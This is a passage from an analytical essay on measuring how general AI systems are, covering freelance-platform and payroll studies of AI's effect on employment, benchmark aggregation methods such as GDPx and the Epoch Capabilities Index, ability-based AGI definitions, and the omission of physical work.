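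Comparing contracts before and after ChatGPT would not isolate the effect of AI, because much else changed in those years. Siddiq and Zhang therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose contracts fell by 15% for translators, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and by 8% for audio producers, whose work is not. The method assumes that translators' contracts would have fallen by 8% without AI and attributes the other 7 percentage points to AI.

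Contracts in translation, the most exposed work, fell by an estimated 7.0% relative to unexposed work. In the last four quarters the gap was 9.6%. Most freelancers are much less exposed than translators, and the same estimates imply a loss of only 2% to 3% for someone with the median exposure score.

The data exclude people who closed their accounts before March 2026, which probably makes the loss look too small. The data also exclude freelancers who joined after 2022. If these newcomers won contracts from established freelancers mainly in exposed fields, part of the 7% loss is work that moved to them.

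Siddiq and Zhang also tested whether signs of skill had become worse predictors of who gets hired. They predicted each freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: how the freelancer describes their own work, their education and employment history, their reputation on the platform, and their hourly rate. They calculated how much each contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the contribution of the first three, which are the signs of skill, fell by 7.8%, while that of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

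Much of the 7.8% follows from the fall in demand, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand and their total had to fall with it. The rise in the contribution of price is more informative. In the last four quarters, demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers more strongly in exposed fields than in others. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to narrow the difference between strong and weak freelancers, so clients have less reason to pay for experience. On this explanation, AI replaces some of the skill in a job, but clients still hire a person to do it.

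### What OpenAI and Upwork found

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT to what clients ask for on Upwork. Three OpenAI employees and three Upwork employees helped write it, so the two companies in effect paid for the research. Both would benefit from the conclusion that businesses will keep hiring freelancers who use AI.

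For each of 63 categories of work, Chin and colleagues divided the category's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. A high ratio means the work makes up a larger part of ChatGPT use than it did of freelance hiring. If AI is replacing freelancers, categories with high ratios should have lost share of Upwork postings since 2023.

| ChatGPT use relative to freelance demand | Change in share of Upwork postings | Categories |
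|---|---|---|
| High, or low | Lost share if high, gained share if low | 43 |
| High | Gained share | 6 |
| Low | Lost share | 14 |

Of the 63 categories, 43 fit the substitution pattern, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Content writing fits it well, as its postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall, whereas the share of postings for video and animation grew by about a third. Video and animation projects were also among those that AI systems mostly failed in the Remote Labor Index.

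The data came from individual consumer accounts, so they probably miss much professional use of AI. Web development's share fell by about 2 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, more than any other category's, but web development made up less than 0.5% of the ChatGPT conversations. Many programmers use separate coding tools, which the sample would not include.

Shares also can't show whether the whole market is growing or shrinking, because some categories must gain share whenever others lose it. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that spending on Upwork fell 3.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $966 million. Upwork blamed faster losses in the roughly 10% of its business most exposed to automation, and changes to Google search that sent it fewer clients. Spending on AI-related work grew 22%. Revenue at Fiverr, a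 rival platform known for small digital jobs, fell 10%, according to Calcalist's *Fiverr shares plunge as AI disruption forces a major outlook cut* (2026).

Freelance platforms are a small and unusual part of the labour market. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that they host mostly short individual contracts and leave out most of what happens within teams and firms. A company can drop a freelancer after one project, but it usually has reasons to keep an employee whose tasks AI has partly taken over.

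### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of employees, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, also using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

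Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Firms mostly reduced employment by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. Employment also fell more in occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them than in those where they work on it with Claude.

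The shortfall amounts to at most about 1.2% of the sample's jobs, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. Employment across all ages grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses.

### Is AI the cause?

Difference-in-differences works only if exposed and unexposed occupations would have followed the same trend without AI. But they differ in many ways, and some of these differences began to matter around the time ChatGPT was released. The US central bank started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, so if exposed occupations are especially sensitive to them, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of higher rates.

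Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and also for remote work and education. The table compares young workers in the most and least exposed groups at firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
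| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed occupations.

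It isn't clear whether researchers should adjust for education. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of recent graduates, and if this made employers less willing to hire them, an estimate without the adjustment wrongly attributes the drop in hiring to AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Researchers can't easily separate the two explanations with the data, because in every occupation in the least exposed group, at most 35% of workers have degrees.

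Exposed occupations did unusually well at the start of the pandemic, so some of their later decline was a return to normal. But by November 2022 they were already back to about their 2018–2019 position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years afterwards.

The gap can also overstate the loss of work when young people choose different occupations. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and 10 who would have become programmers become electricians instead. Exposed occupations now employ 90 and unexposed ones 110, an 18% shortfall by the same calculation, although nobody is out of work. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%.

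### Studies that find little effect

National data show a much smaller gap than ADP's records do. In the government's large American Community Survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. The evidence for an effect is therefore stronger for white-collar businesses than for the economy as a whole.

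In the strongest study finding little effect, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, which avoids comparing people in very different occupations. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than about 2%.

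The Danish and American results are more compatible than they seem. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks, and an average over all workers could hide losses among the youngest. Tracking people who already have jobs also reveals little about people firms never hired.

### Layoffs and unemployment

From May 2023 through October 2026, companies named AI as the reason for 208,000 layoffs in the United States, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total US layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month.

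The count depends on what companies choose to announce. A firm that overhired might attribute to AI cuts it would have made anyway, while another might avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also excludes jobs that firms never advertise, which the ADP data suggest account for most of the effect on young workers.

*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and that hiring had stalled. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers, but a good deal of substitution could happen without raising it. Someone who can't find a first job in marketing might take work in a shop or stay at university, and so not count as unemployed. AI also creates jobs, at least for now. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which exceeds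 all the layoffs Goldman counts.

### Tasks that people used to give to colleagues

AI can take over work without changing anyone's job title. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, conducted by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos. The survey covered ten common kinds of office work, and 20% of respondents said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

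This substitution was spread across all ten tasks. Data analysis came first, with 7.1% of respondents saying AI had taken it over from a person. For reading documents the share was 5.7%, and for keeping records it was 5.3%. These figures imply that people who had handed any tasks to AI named fewer than three of the ten on average. AI is therefore replacing a little human work across many tasks, which is better evidence of breadth than a large loss of work in one occupation would be.

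The survey doesn't measure how much work moved from people to AI. A manager who stopped asking a human assistant for one chart a month would count the same as one who stopped using a whole team of contractors. The assistant may have moved on to more useful work. The survey also doesn't show that AI does the work well, although respondents said they used 66% of AI output with minor changes or none.

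### What employment can't show about breadth

Job losses can be low even if AI has broad abilities. Many employers have yet to reorganize around systems that became available only this year, and cheaper work can attract more customers. Suppose AI cuts the human labour needed for a website from 50 hours to 30. If clients then order 67% more websites, developers work as many hours as before, although AI does 40% of the work on each site. Chin and colleagues found that hourly contracts for AI-related work on Upwork involved about 41% more hours than comparable contracts. This might reflect similar growth in demand, or clients with larger projects might be more likely to ask for AI.

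Heavy job losses in a few fields do not show that AI is general. A system that could only translate might put most translators out of work. Employment data also combine the effects of every AI product on the market, so losses among translators, illustrators and programmers could come from three specialized systems. These data therefore cannot show whether AI meets Nilsson's condition that a single system should learn all the jobs.

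Another weakness of difference-in-differences as a measure of generality is that it detects only substitution that is uneven across occupations. If AI reduced employment by 10% in every occupation, exposed and unexposed occupations would change by the same amount and the estimated effect would be zero. These studies will therefore find less of AI's effect as AI becomes more general.

Results for individual occupations are more useful. In the ADP data, employment of young workers rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but only about 30% of the most exposed ones. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the overall gap between more and less exposed occupations, so the decline extends well beyond programming.

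Even a clear fall in employment does not show that AI can do the whole occupation, because AI may have taken over only the easier part of the work. Upwork says clients now hire people to improve machine translations and to turn AI-written code into working websites.

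## Combining results into one measure of generality

Tests, trials and employment data give separate results for different kinds of work. Measuring how general a system is requires combining these results, and people who agree on all of them can still reach different conclusions if they combine them differently.

### Two systems with the same average

In a hypothetical economy with ten occupations, AI system A can do half the work in every occupation. System B can do all the work in five occupations, which together pay 20% of wages, and none of the work in the other five.

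| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten occupations | 50% | 50% |
| Average weighted by wages | 50% | 20% |
| Share of occupations where it can do at least 90% of the work | 0% | 50% |
| The same, weighted by wages | 0% | 20% |
| Lowest score in any occupation | 50% | 0% |

B is far ahead if the aim is to hand over whole jobs, because A would leave half of every job undone, but A is ahead if the aim is a system that is of some use everywhere. If B's five occupations accounted for 80% of wages instead of 20%, both of its wage-weighted scores would rise to 80%, although it could still do only the same number of jobs.

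The pass mark matters as much as the weights. Lowering it from 90% to 50% increases the number of occupations A passes from zero to all ten. A researcher could avoid depending on a single pass mark by reporting the share of occupations passed at several different marks.

Using the lowest score prevents a system from making up for total failure in one field with success in others. But it also means the result depends on a single occupation. A system that could do 95% of the work in nine occupations and none in the tenth would score 0%, the same as B.

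Rules that depend on individual occupations also need many tasks in each one. Suppose a model has an 84% chance of matching the expert on each task in GDPval, whose public set has five tasks for each of 44 occupations. Its average would be close to 84%, but there would be a 76% chance that at least one occupation scored 40% or less. About 18 occupations would score 100% and clear a 90% pass mark by luck, although the model is equally good at all 44.

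An average also hides which tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compare two systems with equal averages, one of which fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They propose plotting ψ(h), the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and calculating its spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system succeeds at. Their measure of generality is 1/S, which is higher for systems that reliably do tasks up to some difficulty and fail beyond it than for systems whose successes are scattered across difficulty levels.

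This measure works only for comparing systems of similar ability. A system that does every task up to difficulty 10 has a larger spread, and so a lower generality score, than one that stops at difficulty 1. The measure also can't distinguish A from B if every occupation has the same mix of easy and hard tasks and A succeeds equally often at easy and hard tasks, because both systems then succeed at half of the tasks at every level of difficulty. The breadth of a system's work depends on the kinds of work it can do, which difficulty doesn't measure.

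### Which fields should count?

A measure of breadth that gives every occupation the same weight depends on how statisticians draw the boundaries between occupations. If they split one of B's five occupations into three, B's average rises from 5 out of 10 (50%) to 7 out of 12 (58%), even though B hasn't changed.

GDPval follows the economy instead, choosing large sectors and the occupations that earn the most in each. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks this is a mistake. In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from fields that can profit from the strongest models, so a test of those models should cover those fields. Their benchmark, released on 2 November, has 11:

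- chip design, hardware design and software engineering
- cybersecurity, biology and materials science
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- AI alignment and recursive self-improvement, which means AI research that improves AI

They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners, an average of about 19 per field.

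The best model scored 12% on GDPx at launch. The designers wanted tasks that leading models could seldom solve, so this score is not the share of work in these fields that AI can do. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model overall and led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. GPT-6 Astra led in recursive self-improvement and materials science, and Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and, narrowly, software engineering. In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly 0. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place overall by 26 November, despite being weak at software engineering.

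Safety filters complicate the ranking because they may block a model from answering questions it could otherwise answer. Some models' filters block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues also give results without those three fields. An employer cares about what the model will do, but someone judging its generality may care more about what it could do without the filter.

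The case for GDPx is partly about cost. Kan and colleagues point out that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and a more expensive model would be worth using for even fewer. If a cheap model already handles a routine form well enough, progress in the strongest models makes little difference to that form. This gives investors and AI developers a good reason to watch these 11 fields.

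The GDPx score is a poor measure of generality, although SemiAnalysis describes GDPx as a benchmark of "general agentic capability". A system could score 100% and still be unable to process an insurance claim, value a house or answer a taxpayer's letter. Several of the fields it covers, including chip design, alignment and recursive self-improvement, are part of the AI industry's own work, where developers have the most reason to train their models.

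GDPval also measures value, but its sample covers nine sectors, so a model needs more kinds of skill to do well. Its weights come from wages people already earn, like the base-year weights in a price index, while GDPx relies on a forecast of where AI will earn money. If that forecast is wrong, GDPx will have tracked the wrong fields even for its own purpose.

### One scale from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lets a statistical model decide how much each test should count. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded. Every AI model gets a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

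expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α shows how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. Moving from 50% to 73% therefore counts as much as moving from 88% to 95%.

Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, using models that took several of the same tests. If some models took both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test, which is useful because leading models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks.

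The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the previous high of 169 from GPT-6 Astra. In Hong's trial, Claude Fable 5.2 still did not meet an employee's standard.

A single number can also hide an uneven profile. Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these results from soon after Astra's release:

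| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra's mathematics score was 170, a record at the time. Its overall score has since risen to 169, probably because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive and has also changed its statistical method. Someone who used the overall score to choose a model for writing software would have picked the wrong one.

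The index can also mislead about breadth because a model needs results on only four benchmarks to get a score. System B would look excellent if it were tested only in the five occupations it had mastered. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, so that developers can't choose which scores count.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

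The ECI can summarize 41 benchmarks because a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. When Epoch AI ranked models on pairs of benchmarks, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the patterns behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much, so it looks like general capability. The second accounted for much less and was only borderline significant. It was high for models that were good at using computers and completing multi-step tasks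 but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so the article calls it "Claudiness".

Scores on tests that seem unrelated could rise together because a single underlying ability drives performance on all of them. In this case, which the article calls the "deep" world, a developer who raised that ability would improve the model at everything. Scores would also rise together in the "contingent" world, where models have many separate abilities and developers work on each because customers want them all.

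Some evidence suggests that AI systems have a general ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that they have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also rebuild large software packages nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Skills learned on one task evidently transfer to others, at least when the tasks require fairly similar kinds of reasoning.

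Claudiness is weak evidence for the opposite view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step work and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, since it would be less worthwhile if improving one general ability were enough. But they might still do it to speed up progress that would have come anyway.

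Comparing models from different years also inflates the correlations. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, whether or not the tests measure related abilities. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative, and the ranking of such models does change between fields, as it did for Astra and Fable 5.1.

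Which explanation is right matters most for work that nobody has tested. If a general ability drives the scores, a high ECI is a reason to expect a model to learn an unfamiliar job. If developers have paid for each improvement separately, the model may fail at a job they did not prepare it for, despite a high score and an impressive range. Nilsson's idea of an educable system depends on the first explanation being at least partly true. The way to find out is to test models on unusual work, but Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual.

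### A scale with no natural unit

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order but argues that the gaps between their scores come from the formula rather than the models.

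The *Rosetta Stone* paper also tried a formula in which the score rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. This fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve (both explained roughly 87% of the variation), so the data can't show which formula gives the right distances. The paper also found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the earlier step had impressed many people more. The paper suggests its estimates for the older models may be unreliable because few tests cover them. The essay treats the distances as products of the method.

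The same progress looks very different on other scales. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5 scored 150 and Fable 5.2 scores 174, which is 16% more. If the old relationship still held, Fable 5.2's horizon would be about 28 times as long as GPT-5's. Neither figure shows how much more capable the newer model is. The 16% would change if Epoch AI moved the index's zero point. Treating the horizon as capability itself would imply that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised METR's figure from 293 minutes to 719, was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

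The essay's other objection is that the index depends on which tests people build. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. But researchers were also introducing many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. The essay suggests that these benchmarks changed what the index measures. The new tests also separate models more sharply than older ones do, which could make progress look faster. The essay calls this evidence "far from conclusive", because a real acceleration might produce the same pattern.

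What the index counts as general capability depends partly on which tests people build, and they build tests for abilities they find interesting and easy to grade. This is a serious problem for anyone using the index to measure generality, whether or not progress really accelerated. If researchers added ten coding tests, a model especially good at coding could rise in the index without being able to do any new kind of work. The index is still good evidence that one model is more capable than another overall, especially when the gap is large.

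The essay concludes that economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, because people know why a doubling of unemployment matters but not why an ECI of 300 would. That is a good argument for using them to measure impact, but as measures of breadth they still have the weakness that a large economic effect can come from a few fields.

### Scoring human abilities

Another approach compares a system's mental abilities with a person's, without considering economic work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many tests vary together. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the total score.

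| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

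GPT-5's total score is much higher than GPT-4's, but both models' lowest score is zero, because neither could retain new information from recent experience. If passing an ability requires 90% of the available points, GPT-4 passes none of the ten abilities and GPT-5 passes three. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

The table shows the advantage of publishing a profile along with the total. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, but it would remember nothing from one working day to the next. An employer would want to know that before anything else. Equal weights encourage breadth, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended, but they don't show which missing abilities would make a worker useless.

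The approach partly answers Davis's objection that exams leave out whatever nearly every adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues include very simple questions, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. The approach answers Ackerman's objection less well. The theory describes how abilities vary among people, but an AI system might do the same work in a different way. For example, a bookkeeping system with no long-term memory might keep notes and reread them each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately so that such workarounds can't hide a weakness, but an employer may only care that the accounts are right.

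They say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. The standard is one well-educated adult, who wouldn't be expected to know medicine, law and plumbing. A system could therefore score 100% and still need years of training before it could do most jobs, or score well below that and already do many of them.

### Levels of generality

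Other researchers grade systems by level because they think asking whether a system is AGI is the wrong question. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can do. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general one. Chess programs can be superhuman and narrow, while Morris and colleagues classed the leading chatbots of 2023 as emerging and general.

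Keeping the two ratings separate prevents excellent performance in one field from being mistaken for breadth. But range has only two possible ratings, and a general system has to reach its level on "most" of a wide range of tasks, a term the charter also left undefined. If "most" means more than half, system B fails with five of ten occupations and would pass with six.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) offers a finer scale, grading an AI agent on its autonomy, its ability to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and its generality. It keeps the four grades as a profile instead of adding them up. A driverless car, for example, can have high autonomy but very little generality. Such grades are easy to understand and hard to misuse as precise measurements. But they are too coarse to track monthly progress, and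 someone still has to decide which tasks a system must do to earn each grade.

### Physical work

Most of these measures leave out physical work, which is a large gap. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch, Morris and colleagues consider only non-physical tasks, and GDPx includes designing hardware but not assembling it. The OECD's indicators are an exception because they count robot intelligence as one of nine abilities.

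Omitting physical work leaves out a lot of jobs. In its May 2023 survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 152 million jobs in 22 broad occupational groups. Eight of these groups consist mainly of physical work: food preparation, transport and warehousing, factory production, health-care support, construction, repair, cleaning and groundskeeping, and farming. They had about 60 million jobs, or 39% of the total. Adding nurses, police officers and personal-care workers such as hairdressers would raise the share to about 45%.

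The same eight groups earned only about 27% of wages, so the choice of weights matters here too. A system that could do no physical work would need to do 82% of the remaining jobs to cover half of all jobs, but only enough of them to account for about 68% of the remaining wages to cover half of all wages. It could therefore meet one reading of the charter while being unable to do the work of almost two in five employees.

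AI can help with physical work without a robot. Epoch AI suggests testing whether AI can talk a less-skilled technician through repairing a broken machine on a factory floor. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that this did not yet seem within reach. Success would be valuable, but it would count as helping a worker rather than replacing one, because the technician would still do the physical part.

To replace the worker, a robot must string many actions together, and small failure rates compound as they do in office work. If preparing a patient's breakfast took 20 steps and a robot had an independent 95% chance of completing each one, it would finish only 36% of the time. A high success rate at picking up objects is therefore weak evidence that a robot could work as a home health aide. Nilsson's condition about a single system applies here too. A company that trains one model to answer questions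 and another to move a robot's arms covers more of the economy's work without making either model more general.
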